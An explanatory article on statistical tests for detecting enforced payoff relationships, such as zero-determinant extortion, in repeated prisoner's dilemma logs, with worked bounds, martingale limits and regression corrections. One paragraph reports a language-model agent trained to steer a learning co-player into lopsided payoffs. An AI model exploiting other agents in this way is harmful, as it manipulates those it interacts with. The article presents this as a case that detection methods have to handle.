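# Statistical tests for enforced payoff relationships between agents

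## What it means for one agent to enforce a payoff relationship

An agent enforces a payoff relationship when its strategy guarantees a particular relation between its own average payoff and another agent's in a repeated interaction, whatever the other agent does. Most of what theorists know about such relationships comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player of this game can set the other player's average payoff at a chosen level, or make their own gains a chosen multiple of the other's, by following a rule made up of four probabilities. An observer would see little sign of this in a few rounds of play, and whether a longer record would reveal it is a statistical question.

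### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The focal agent, X, is the one that an investigator suspects of enforcing something; the other is the co-player, Y. The usual payoffs are these, with X's move written first:

| Outcome | X receives | Y receives |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 |
| CD | 0 | 5 |
| DC | 5 | 0 |
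| DD | 1 | 1 |

In a single round, an agent gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because each agent then averages only 2.5 per round.

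When two agents interact repeatedly, each can base its choice on what has happened so far. A match is a run of rounds between the same two agents, and a log records one or more matches. The symbols π_X and π_Y stand for the two agents' average payoffs per round.

A memory-one strategy responds only to the previous round. It is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD. It also needs a first move, which usually matters little in a long match. Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). An unconditional strategy has the same number in all four places, so X cooperates with that probability in every round.

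### "Whatever the co-player does"

One program will serve as the running example. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds against a computer. One of their four programs, "strong extortion", defected in the first round and then cooperated with probabilities (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). It enforces

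π_X − 1 = 3(π_Y − 1).

The 1 on each side is the payoff for mutual defection, so X's gain above that level is three times Y's, and this multiple is called the extortion factor, χ.

The relation is easy to check against a particular co-player. Suppose Y always cooperates. Then only CC and DC can occur; call the long-run share of CC rounds *a*. X cooperates with probability 9/13 after CC and 7/13 after DC, so *a* = (9/13)*a* + (7/13)(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 7/11. X therefore averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, about 3.73, and Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, about 1.91. The same kind of sum for two other co-players gives different payoffs and the same ratio of gains, except where there is no gain to divide:

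| What Y does | π_X | π_Y | X's gain above 1 | Y's gain above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Consider a second program that ignores Y and cooperates at random in 7 rounds out of 11. Against a Y that always cooperates, the averages are again 3.73 and 1.91, so payoff totals from that pairing cannot distinguish the two programs, however many are collected. Against a Y that always defects, the second program averages 0.36 and Y gets 3.55, which is far from the extortion line. The second program therefore does not enforce the relation as the first does, and its payoffs satisfied it in the first pairing only because Y always cooperated.

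*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) defines enforcement using a quantity that depends on the two actions in a round, here (X's payoff − 1) − 3(Y's payoff − 1). X's strategy enforces the relation if the expected average of that quantity is zero against every opponent strategy, including those that remember the whole match or change tactics halfway through. Press and Dyson proved that Y cannot avoid the relation by using a longer memory, because for any long-memory strategy there is a memory-one strategy that would produce the same average scores against X.

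The enforced relationship is between expected payoffs. The payoffs of a single match scatter around the line, and in a short match the opening moves can shift them off it. Some relationships hold exactly only in the limit of an infinitely long match. Dimou and McAvoy show that this is true of equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so tit-for-tat only approximately equalizes payoffs in any finite match.

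This makes enforcement hard to establish from a log. The log records only the co-players X met and what they did, but a claim of enforcement covers every possible co-player.

### The discovery and the forms it takes

Press came across zero-determinant (ZD) strategies while searching for pairs of memory-one strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning, as he recounts in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). His search program kept crashing, each time at a different point, and the points all turned out to lie on a plane. The program worked only where a player's strategy affects that player's own score, and at those points it does not. Press showed this to Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later. They named the strategies after a determinant that vanishes in the proof. Karl Sigmund and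 Martin Nowak remarked in the same discussion that they had already known how to pin an opponent's payoff to a fixed level, but had not known about the wider family.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) plots Y's average payoff (vertical axis) against X's (horizontal axis) for a fixed strategy of X and many strategies of Y. In general, the resulting points fill a polygon, but if X plays a ZD strategy, they all lie on a line. The line is π_Y − *l* = *s*(π_X − *l*), where *s* is the slope and the baseline *l* is the payoff at which the line crosses the diagonal of equal payoffs.

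From these two numbers one can write down the strategy. The documentation of Axelrod, a Python library of strategies for this game, gives formulas that for the present payoffs become:

- after CC, cooperate with probability 1 − φ(1 − *s*)(3 − *l*)
- after CD, 1 − φ[(5 − *l*) + *sl*]
- after DC, φ[*l* + *s*(5 − *l*)]
- after DD, φ(1 − *s*)(*l* − 1)

The multiplier φ must be positive and small enough to keep all four numbers between 0 and 1, but it does not affect the line. With *l* = 1 and *s* = 1/3, setting φ = 3/13 gives strong extortion, and half that value gives (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), Press and Dyson's example of an extortion factor of 3. So even knowing the line exactly would not be enough to identify the strategy.

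Four forms have names:

| Form | Relation | Line in the payoff plane | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | π_X − 1 = χ(π_Y − 1), χ > 1 | From (1, 1) upward, below the diagonal | (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), χ = 3 |
| Generous | 3 − π_X = χ(3 − π_Y), χ > 1 | Up to (3, 3), above the diagonal | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), χ = 3 |
| Fair | π_X = π_Y | The diagonal itself | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Equaliser | π_Y = a constant from 1 to 3 | Horizontal | (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), constant 2 |

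The slope of an extortionate or generous line is 1/χ, so a more extortionate strategy, which has a larger χ, produces a flatter line. Press and Dyson calculate that as χ grows without bound, X's best score approaches 13/3 while Y's best score falls toward 1, and in that limit Y has no reason to cooperate.

The generous form came from a commentary by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, which Shulman (2012) explains in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In this form, X bears the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. If Y always defects against the generous strategy in the table, X averages 0.69, a shortfall of 2.31, and Y averages 2.23, a shortfall of 0.77.

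The equaliser in the table comes from *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026). Y can move X's average payoff anywhere from 0.75 (by always defecting) to 3.67 (by always cooperating), but Y's own average stays at 2. X cannot fix its own average in the same way. Press and Dyson found that the only formal solution for doing so is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats X's first move forever.

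Dimou and McAvoy set out how an unconditional strategy also enforces a line. When X ignores Y's moves, each of Y's two actions has a fixed pair of expected payoffs, and any mixture of the two falls on the segment between them. If X chooses its action by tossing a fair coin every round, the segment runs from (0.5, 3) to (4, 1.5). These lines slope downward, so X's payoff falls as Y's rises. A straight line is therefore not enough to show that X is extorting Y, or even that X reacts to Y.

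### Why anyone would test for it

The main worry is that one agent will use enforcement to exploit the other. Against strong extortion, Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns Y 1.91 and X 3.73. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski think the exploited player would find this hard to notice, because no single selfish move reveals an extortioner, whose rule looks like ordinary conditional cooperation with a slight bias in the extortioner's favour.

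Y's best response depends on whether X can revise its strategy. If X's strategy is fixed, Press and Dyson argue, refusing to cooperate only hurts Y; if X can revise it, refusing may win Y better terms, and the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

Enforcement can equally well support cooperation. Ueda points out that when the enforced line has a positive slope, a co-player that learns to raise its own payoff also raises X's. Press proposed using equalisers for what he called an enforceable treaty, in which each side sets the other's score to 3. If one side's score drops, the other must have broken the agreement, and the injured side may lower the offender's score by the same amount for the same length of time before restoring it. Neither side can gain by secretly breaking the treaty, since neither controls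 its own score. A test that detected enforcement here would be detecting the mechanism that sustains cooperation.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model to steer a second one that was itself learning between games. In a prisoner's dilemma where the mutual-defection payoff was 1, the steering agent received 3.96 per round and its co-player received 0.10. In a stag hunt, a game in which both agents do best if they coordinate, the same method raised both from 1.30 to about 3.96. The prisoner's dilemma result is plainly exploitation, but it does not lie on an extortionate line, because an extortionate strategy never leaves the co-player below the mutual-defection payoff while the extorting player is above it. Exploitation and enforcement therefore need separate tests, even though they overlap.

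A high score is not a sign of enforcement either. In a computer tournament run by Stewart and Plotkin, an extortionate strategy with χ = 2 came second in matches won but second to last in total points. Shulman cites the tournament to counter the more excited coverage of the discovery. Results conflict on whether extortion earns more than generosity against people. It earned less in the Kiel and Hamburg experiment, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) report the reverse in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*.

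### What a log may hold

The least detailed logs record only each agent's total score for the match. If both agents scored 120 over 60 rounds, they may have cooperated together 30 times and defected together 30 times, or they may have played 20 rounds each of CD, DC and DD, with no mutual cooperation. Totals also omit the order of the rounds, which matters because a memory-one strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on the outcome of the previous round.

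A more detailed log lists the payoffs in each round. In this game, without payoff noise (random error in the payoffs as the agents receive them or as someone records them), each round's payoffs reveal both moves, because the four payoff pairs (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1) are all different. X's payoffs alone are enough, since 3, 0, 5 and 1 are also all different. The investigator needs to know the payoff scale, however. The students in Germany played for a tenth of these amounts in euros, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a later reanalysis of their data, so in euros the strong extortion relation is π_X − 0.10 = 3(π_Y − 0.10).

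The third kind of log also records the actions. This adds nothing when the payoffs are noiseless, but if there is enough noise to mistake a 0 for a 1, the investigator needs the recorded actions to reconstruct the play. No log contains the probabilities behind the actions, so the investigator has to estimate them. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* stresses that *exactly* extortionate play requires a precise algebraic relation among those probabilities. Estimates from a finite log will almost never satisfy that relation exactly.

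That is why the question calls for statistical tests, and three terms recur in them. A null hypothesis is the default claim that a test can reject, for instance that X's strategy enforces no relation. A false positive is a log that passes a test for enforcement, or for exploitation, when there is none. Power is the probability that a test detects enforcement when X is enforcing a relation.

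## The trace that enforcement leaves in a finite record

A ZD strategy keeps payoffs on its line by correcting after each round. X becomes more likely to cooperate if the round leaves it with more than the relation allows, and more likely to defect if the round leaves it with less. The size of each correction is exact, so a tester can calculate how far payoffs should deviate from the line in a match of a given length and compare that with a log of the match.

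### The correction after one round

Let s_X and s_Y be the payoffs to X and Y in a single round. For strong extortion, the discrepancy of a round is (s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1), the amount by which its payoffs depart from the enforced relation. In the table, X's move is 1 if X cooperates and 0 if X defects. The last column is the probability that X cooperates in the next round minus X's move in the current round.

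| Outcome | Discrepancy | X's move | Probability of cooperating next | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −4 | 1 | 9/13 | −4/13 |
| CD | −13 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| DC | 7 | 0 | 7/13 | 7/13 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the expected change is one thirteenth of the discrepancy. Every ZD strategy has this property, with its own number in place of 13.

Now add up the changes over a match of T rounds. The change from round 1 to round 2, plus the change from round 2 to round 3, and so on, leaves only the difference between the end and the beginning, because each round in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Therefore

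expected total discrepancy = 13 × (probability that X cooperates in round T + 1 − probability that X cooperates in round 1).

Y can influence this total only through X's probability of cooperating at the end. Since both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected total is always within 13 points of zero, however long the match is.

Strong extortion always opens with defection, which makes the second probability zero and the expected total zero or positive. The opening move therefore gives X a small advantage beyond the enforced relation. Against a Y that always cooperates, the expected total settles at 13 × 7/11, or about 8.3 points, which adds 0.14 to the average discrepancy over 60 rounds.

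### Akin's lemma

The same cancellation works for any memory-one strategy, ZD or not. Call its four probabilities p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, and let v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD be the long-run shares of the four outcomes. Then

(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0,

whatever strategy Y uses. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives the equation in this form under the name of Akin's lemma. The mathematician Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, was studying strategies that stabilise cooperation, in the sense that neither player gains by abandoning them and a player who pushes the other below the cooperative payoff also lowers their own.

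One can read the lemma to mean that two measures of how often X cooperates must agree in a long match. The first is the share of rounds in which X cooperated, and the second is the average of the cooperation probabilities that X's strategy prescribes after each round. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) extends the argument to strategies that respond to the last *n* rounds.

For simple strategies, the lemma gives constraints that can be checked by counting outcomes. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (Ueda, 2020) lists them for the deterministic memory-one strategies. Against tit-for-tat, CD and DC must occur equally often in the long run. Against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1, CD must occur as often as DD. For the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its own first move forever,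 the lemma gives no constraint.

Most of these constraints concern how often the outcomes occur and do not imply a linear relation between payoffs. A ZD strategy is the special case in which the four coefficients in the lemma are proportional to the four discrepancies.

### Ueda's bound

The lemma assumes that the long-run shares exist, but Y can prevent this. In Ueda's example, Y plays against tit-for-tat in alternating blocks of cooperation and defection, and each block ends at three times the round number at which the previous one ended. Y's overall rate of cooperation then keeps swinging between about a quarter and three quarters, so the long-run shares never settle.

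In October 2026 Ueda proved a stronger result that holds even if the shares do not settle. Under any ZD strategy, the absolute value of the total expected discrepancy stays below a constant independent of the match's length. With two actions, this constant, W, is the number that relates discrepancies to changes in cooperation. For strong extortion, W is 13.

His worked example is the equaliser with target 2, (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). The discrepancy, s_Y − 2, is 1, 3, −2 and −1 after CC, CD, DC and DD. The changes in X's cooperation are −1/3, −1, 2/3 and 1/3, so W is 3, with the sign reversed because X must cooperate less when Y has received too much. Y's expected total over T rounds is therefore within 3 points of 2T, and after 60 rounds Y's expected average is within 0.05 of the target. Ueda checked this by averaging a million simulated matches in which both players cooperated in the first round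 and Y then moved at random. The difference between Y's average total and 2T stayed within the bound, and by the cancellation formula it should level off at 12/7, about 1.7 points.

For tit-for-tat and the relation π_X = π_Y, W is 5. Tit-for-tat is deterministic, so the bound applies to the actual totals as well as the expected ones. If X plays tit-for-tat in this game, its total can never differ from Y's by more than 5 points, whatever Y does. If the totals in a log differ by 10 points, X was not playing tit-for-tat.

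### Adding chance

Strong extortion does leave something to chance, and a single match will not follow the expected values. Write x_t for X's move in round t (1 or 0) and p_t for the probability with which X's strategy made it cooperate in that round. The total discrepancy that a log will show is then exactly

13(p_{T+1} − x_1) − 13[(x_2 − p_2) + (x_3 − p_3) + … + (x_T − p_T)].

The first term comes from the start and end of the match and is never larger than 13. The sum in square brackets measures how much more often X cooperated, by chance, than its own probabilities implied.

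That sum is a martingale, a running total whose next step averages zero given everything that has happened so far. The usual example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the next bet gains nothing on average even if the gambler changes the stakes after a run of wins. Similarly, Y can change X's probability of cooperating by studying the whole match, learning, or changing tactics halfway through, but it cannot know X's next random draw. The argument would fail if Y knew X's draws in advance, as could happen if the two agents were copies of one program with the same random seed.

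The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability that a martingale moves far from its starting value. Each step here lies in an interval of width 1, so after *n* steps the probability that the sum is *a* or more away from zero is at most 2exp(−2a²/n). This bound holds for any Y.

The martingale central limit theorem gives tighter limits but needs an extra condition. Each step has variance p_t(1 − p_t), and if the accumulated variance grows predictably, the sum divided by the square root of that variance is approximately standard normal. An adaptive Y usually satisfies this condition, but a Y that tries to mislead the investigator could violate it by cooperating until the total happens to look extreme and then defecting for the rest of the match. Strong extortion would respond by defecting too, so every later discrepancy would be zero and the total would stay extreme. The Azuma–Hoeffding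 limit for a match of fixed length would still be valid.

### Numbers for the running example

The figures below are original calculations from the program's four probabilities and the payoffs, not published results.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible expected average discrepancy | 0.22 | 0.026 |
| Standard deviation of the average, Y always cooperates | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of the average, Y cooperates at random half the time | 0.58 | 0.20 |
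| 95% limit from Azuma–Hoeffding, any Y | 2.50 | 0.82 |

The first row is 13/60 and 13/500. For the second row, 7/11 of rounds against a full cooperator are CC and 4/11 are DC. The variance of X's next move is (9/13)(4/13) = 36/169 after CC and (7/13)(6/13) = 42/169 after DC. Averaging these with weights 7/11 and 4/11 and multiplying by 13² gives 420/11, or about 38.2 per round. The standard deviation per round is 6.18, and dividing it by the square root of the number of rounds gives 0.80 for 60 rounds and 0.28 for 500.

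The enforced relation accounts for very little of what an investigator would see in a 60-round match. Luck typically moves the average discrepancy several times further than the two ends of the match can. As the number of rounds grows, the effect of the ends shrinks in inverse proportion to that number, while the effect of luck shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

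Strong extortion is somewhat more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, so the rounds are not independent, and discrepancies of the same sign tend to come in runs. The discrepancy is −4 in 7/11 of rounds and 7 in the other 4/11, which gives a variance of 28. If the rounds were independent, the mean discrepancy over 60 rounds would have a standard deviation of 0.68, but the runs raise it to 0.80.

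### The test

Suppose the investigator has a particular relation in mind before looking at the log. The test then goes as follows.

1. Write down the relation, on the payoff scale the agents actually used, and the largest W to allow for.
2. Compute the discrepancy in each round and take the average over all T rounds.
3. Reject enforcement at the 5% level if the average is further from zero than W/T + W√(ln 40 / 2T).

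The test's null hypothesis is that X enforces the relation, so a rejection counts against enforcement. Passing the test does not establish enforcement, since many agents that enforce nothing would also stay within the limits.

The program that cooperates at random in 7 rounds out of 11 fails the test when Y always defects, because its average discrepancy is about −8.3, which is outside the 60-round limit of 2.50. It passes when Y always cooperates, however long the match.

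The test also has trouble distinguishing similar extortion factors in short matches. Suppose X extorts with a factor of 2 and the investigator tests for a factor of 3. Against a full cooperator, X averages 3.5 and Y averages 2.25, so the average discrepancy is −1.25. That is well inside the limit for 60 rounds but outside the limit for 500. The normal approximation would narrow these limits to about 1.6 and 0.5 against a full cooperator, but 1.6 is still too wide to separate the two factors in 60 rounds.

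The investigator has to choose W because the relation alone does not determine it. Press and Dyson's example, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), makes corrections half the size of strong extortion's, so its W is 26 and its payoffs return to the line more slowly. Against a full cooperator, the standard deviation of its average discrepancy after 60 rounds is 1.32, compared with 0.80 for strong extortion. Ueda calls strategies with a smaller W more powerful because their payoffs return to the line faster, and notes that finding them is an open problem. Making the corrections smaller can make W arbitrarily large, so an investigator who set no upper limit on W could never reject enforcement.

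### Enforcers with other kinds of memory

So far X has used a memory-one strategy, meaning it chooses each move based only on the previous round. An agent with a longer memory might enforce relations that no memory-one strategy could, and a test built on memory-one strategies would then miss them.

Dimou and McAvoy showed in 2025 that, in ordinary repeated games, a longer memory does not let X enforce more relations. If any strategy enforces a relation, then so does a rule that uses only Y's move in the previous round and the *probability* with which X cooperated in that round. They call this a two-point reactive learning strategy, because X always mixes two fixed ways of acting. One keeps the expected discrepancy at or above zero whatever Y does, and the other keeps it at or below zero. If X has two such ways of acting, it can enforce the relation in a long enough match; otherwise, no strategy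 can. The theorem also covers constraints that are not linear in the payoffs.

This makes it easy to check whether a suspected relation is possible. In the running example, defecting gives a discrepancy of 7 or 0 and cooperating gives −4 or −13, so the condition holds. For games with more actions, Dimou and McAvoy show that the check can be done in polynomial time with a linear program.

The theorem establishes what X could do, but an actual enforcer may work differently. For example, strong extortion has a reactive learning version that enforces the same line. If X last cooperated with probability *p* and Y cooperated, X now cooperates with probability (9/13)*p* + (7/13)(1 − *p*). If Y defected, X defects. A log would contain X's moves but not *p*, so an investigator who assumed that X was responding to its own last move would describe the wrong rule.

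A third kind of enforcer keeps a running total of the discrepancies and chooses the action that pushes it back toward zero. Ueda (2026) studies these "feedback" strategies in *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games*. For an extortion factor of 3, X defects while the total is zero or negative and cooperates while it is positive. With the present payoffs, the total then stays between −12 and 7. Against a full cooperator, X settles into an 11-round cycle with seven cooperations and four defections.

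The table compares the scatter that each of these agents would produce against a Y that always cooperates. These are again original calculations.

| How X enforces a factor of 3 | Standard deviation of the average, 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the running total | 0 | 0 |
| Reactive learning version of strong extortion | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Strong extortion | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Press and Dyson's strategy, with half-size corrections | 1.32 | 0.46 |

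The limits for W = 13 are wide enough to contain the first three totals. Checking only whether a total falls within them would miss that the first stays within a few points of zero for hundreds of rounds, which is much too close for a randomising ZD strategy. This is reason to suspect that X is keeping track of the running total.

### Matches that end at random

In many experiments and models, each round is followed by another with a fixed probability λ, so matches last 1/(1 − λ) rounds on average. Theorists usually call λ the discount factor, because the mathematics is the same if the agents care less about later rounds. End effects no longer fade in such a match, so X has to account for them in its strategy.

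*Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) shows how X can enforce the relation. X must be able to assign a number to each of its own actions so that the discrepancy in every round equals the number for X's current action, minus λ times the expected number for its next action, minus (1 − λ) times the expected number for its opening action. The discounted discrepancies then cancel exactly in expectation, so the relation holds in expectation.

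X can do this only if matches are long enough on average. Dimou and McAvoy give a formula for the smallest workable λ, and with the payoffs used here it produces the following:

| Relation | Smallest λ | Average match length |
|---|---|---|
| Equaliser | 1/2 | 2 rounds |
| Extortion factor 3 | 9/13 | 3.25 rounds |
| Extortion factor 2 | 7/9 | 4.5 rounds |
| Equal payoffs | 1 | Infinite |

Harsher extortion is possible in shorter matches. At the threshold for a factor of 3, X opens with defection and then plays (1, 0, 7/9, 0). X always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and few observers would take that for extortion.

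Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derived the same threshold for equalisers by a different method. They also proved that, among memory-one strategies in these games, only ZD strategies and unconditional ones enforce a linear relation. An investigator with good reason to think that X responds only to the last round therefore needs to consider only these two kinds of strategy.

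Random endings make the test a little simpler. If the chance of another round does not depend on how the agents play, and X has adjusted its strategy to λ, the expected total discrepancy of a match is exactly zero. The investigator can then average the totals over many matches and compare the result with zero, with no allowance for the ends. The test requires each match's total rather than its average per round, because dividing by length gives short matches too much weight and the discrepancies no longer cancel.

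### Games in which the payoffs change

In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on the state of the environment, which the agents' actions may affect. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that an agent can use to discover strategies that enforce a chosen linear relation between the agents' payoffs, exactly or approximately. The agent learns these strategies from experience alone, without coordinating with the other agent.

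One of their examples is a game with a coin that is alternately blue and red. One agent is blue, the other is red, and each decides whether to pick up the coin. An agent that picks it up gains *b*, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses *c*. An agent cooperates by taking only coins of its own colour. If both always cooperate, the blue agent gets *b* and the red agent gets nothing when the coin is blue, and the reverse when it is red. The discrepancy for equal payoffs is then *b*, −*b*, *b*, −*b*, .... Payoffs are unequal in every single round, even though the relation holds exactly over every two consecutive rounds. An investigator who had only the rounds with blue coins would wrongly conclude that the relation fails, so the log should record the state as well as the moves.

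Ueda defines enforcement in stochastic games by the bound on total expected discrepancy, and asks when feedback strategies meet it. In each state, X uses one action to raise the total and another to lower it. When the current state and the agents' moves determine the next state, the strategy works exactly when, whatever Y does, the discrepancies add up to zero or more over any cycle of states in which X is trying to raise the total, and to zero or less over any cycle in which X is trying to lower it. The total then stays below the largest possible one-round discrepancy multiplied by one more than the number of states. It is still unknown whether something similar holds when the state changes at random.

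A longer memory does help in a prisoner's dilemma that alternates between two sets of payoffs. Ueda sorts the possible payoffs into twelve cases. Memory-one ZD strategies can equalise the players' payoffs in four of them, and feedback strategies can do so in eight, plus some borderline instances of the rest. A method that looked only for responses to the previous round would miss the additional enforcers. The average discrepancy would still reveal a departure from the relation, since the bound on the total discrepancy does not depend on how X remembers past rounds.

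### Firms choosing how much to produce

The theory also applies to games with a continuous range of actions. In Cournot's oligopoly model, a few firms each decide how much of the same good to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises. In *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025), Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose looked for strategies that switch between two levels of output and enforce a relation between one firm's profit and the average profit of its rivals.

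They found that no equaliser of this type exists. If the rivals produce nothing, they earn nothing, so the only profit X could hold them to is zero. But if they flood the market, the price drops to zero and they lose their production costs, whatever X does. The same two responses would defeat a strategy with any number of output levels, so an investigator can rule out equalisers in this market without any data.

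X can, however, make its own profit match the rivals' average. Against a single rival, it can do this by switching between the output a monopolist would choose and an output so large that the price falls to zero. An extortion factor above 1 is impossible with two output levels. In simulations, the matching strategy led the firms toward collusion, at their customers' expense, when X faced one rival that gradually learned to raise its own profit, but not when it faced two such rivals.

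## Payoff totals across many co-players

If a log holds only totals, each match gives one pair of average payoffs, which is a single point in the payoff plane, and any number of lines pass through it. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, one student averaged 1.28 against the strong extortion program, which averaged 2.20. Another student's match against a milder program, with an extortion factor of 1.5, ended with the same two averages. From these averages alone, an investigator could not have told which program either student had played.

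Chance also affects where a match's point falls. Strong extortion also averaged 2.20 against another student, but that student averaged 1.70. The program's gain above 1 was 4.2 times the co-player's in the first match and 1.7 times in the second, although its strategy fixes the factor at 3.

Two kinds of co-player are not enough either, since a line passes through any two points. Suppose X plays win-stay, lose-shift and opens with cooperation. If Y always cooperates, both agents average 3. If Y always defects, Y still averages 3 but X averages 0.5. These two points lie on a horizontal line, as they would if X were an equaliser. But if Y cooperates at random half the time, both agents average 2.25, which puts the third point well below that line.

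### Fitting a line

The remedy is to keep X's strategy the same, have it play many different co-players, and plot one point for each. The investigator then regresses Y's average payoff on X's, which means finding the line

π_Y = intercept + slope × π_X

that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope equals the covariance of the two averages divided by the variance of X's average.

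| Relation enforced by X | Slope | Intercept | Where the line meets the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | (1, 1) |
| Generosity, factor 3 | 1/3 | 2 | (3, 3) |
| Equal payoffs | 1 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Equaliser, target 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) |

Extortionate and generous strategies can produce the same slope, so the investigator also needs the intercept to distinguish them. The scatter matters as much as either number, because a regression can fit a line to any set of points. If X enforces the relation, the points should lie no further from the line than expected by chance in matches of that length. Wider scatter suggests that X's strategy leaves Y some influence over the relation between their payoffs.

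The co-players must behave differently from one another, or the points will bunch together and the slope will be poorly determined. They may change tactics during a match, but X must keep to one strategy. If X changes strategy between co-players, the points may fall on several lines, and the fitted line may not describe any of them.

### How noise flattens the slope

Ordinary regression assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis is free of error. Here that variable is X's average payoff, which payoff noise affects as much as it affects Y's. Noise in Y's average only adds vertical scatter, but noise in X's average spreads the points sideways without any matching change in Y, which flattens the fitted line. Statisticians call this problem errors in variables.

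When the errors in the two averages are independent, the slope to expect is

true slope × (true spread)² / [(true spread)² + (noise per round)²/T],

where T is the number of rounds in a match. The true spread is the standard deviation, across co-players, of the averages X would have without noise.

Suppose that X plays strong extortion, its true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, and each recorded payoff contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, which is large in a game whose payoffs run from 0 to 5. Over 60 rounds, the error in X's average has a variance of 9/60 = 0.15, and the true averages have a variance of 0.36. The expected slope is therefore (1/3) × 0.36/(0.36 + 0.15), or about 0.24.

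| Rounds per match | Standard deviation of the error in X's average | Expected slope | Apparent extortion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

Extortion therefore looks harsher than it is, and in very short matches it looks much like an equaliser. The same happens to generosity. An equaliser's slope is already zero and independent noise doesn't change it, so a flat line may mean either that X holds Y's payoff constant or that noise has flattened a nonzero slope.

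Adding co-players does not help. Using a thousand 60-round matches instead of twenty would only make the estimate vary less around 0.24. The investigator needs longer matches, co-players that differ more, or more accurate payoffs. Longer matches do not help if the error is constant throughout a match, such as one from a wrong exchange rate, because it does not average out.

Flattening also changes the intercept, because a regression line always passes through the mean of the points. Suppose X plays tit-for-tat, which approximately equalises payoffs, and the noise and spread are as before. The expected slope in 60-round matches is 0.71, and the fitted line crosses the diagonal at the mean payoff. If most co-players cooperate, that point is close to (3, 3), and X appears mildly generous. If most defect, it is close to (1, 1), and X appears mildly extortionate.

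### Correcting for the noise

An investigator who knows the variance of the noise can subtract it. In the 60-round example, the variance of X's recorded average is 0.51 and its covariance with Y's is 0.12. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.15 leaves 0.36, and 0.12/0.36 recovers the slope of 1/3. To estimate the noise, two people can record the same payoffs independently and compare their records.

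Deming regression needs only the ratio of the two error variances. It allows for error in both directions when it measures how far each point is from the line. Let V_X and V_Y be the variances of the recorded averages, and C their covariance. When the errors in the two averages are equally large and independent, the slope is

[V_Y − V_X + √((V_Y − V_X)² + 4C²)] / 2C.

In the example, V_Y is 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19, so the slope is (−0.32 + 0.40)/0.24, which is again 1/3.

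If even the ratio is unknown, the investigator can run the regression both ways. Regressing Y on X underestimates a positive slope, while regressing X on Y and taking the reciprocal of the slope overestimates it, if the errors are independent. In the example, the two estimates are 0.24 and 1.58 for 60-round matches, a range that includes equal payoffs, and 0.32 and 0.48 for 500-round matches.

With accurate records of the moves, an investigator can also use the co-players' cooperation rates to estimate the slope of Y's payoff against X's. The investigator regresses each agent's average payoff on Y's cooperation rate and divides Y's coefficient by X's. Payoff noise adds scatter to both regressions but does not flatten their slopes, because the noisy payoffs are no longer on the horizontal axis.

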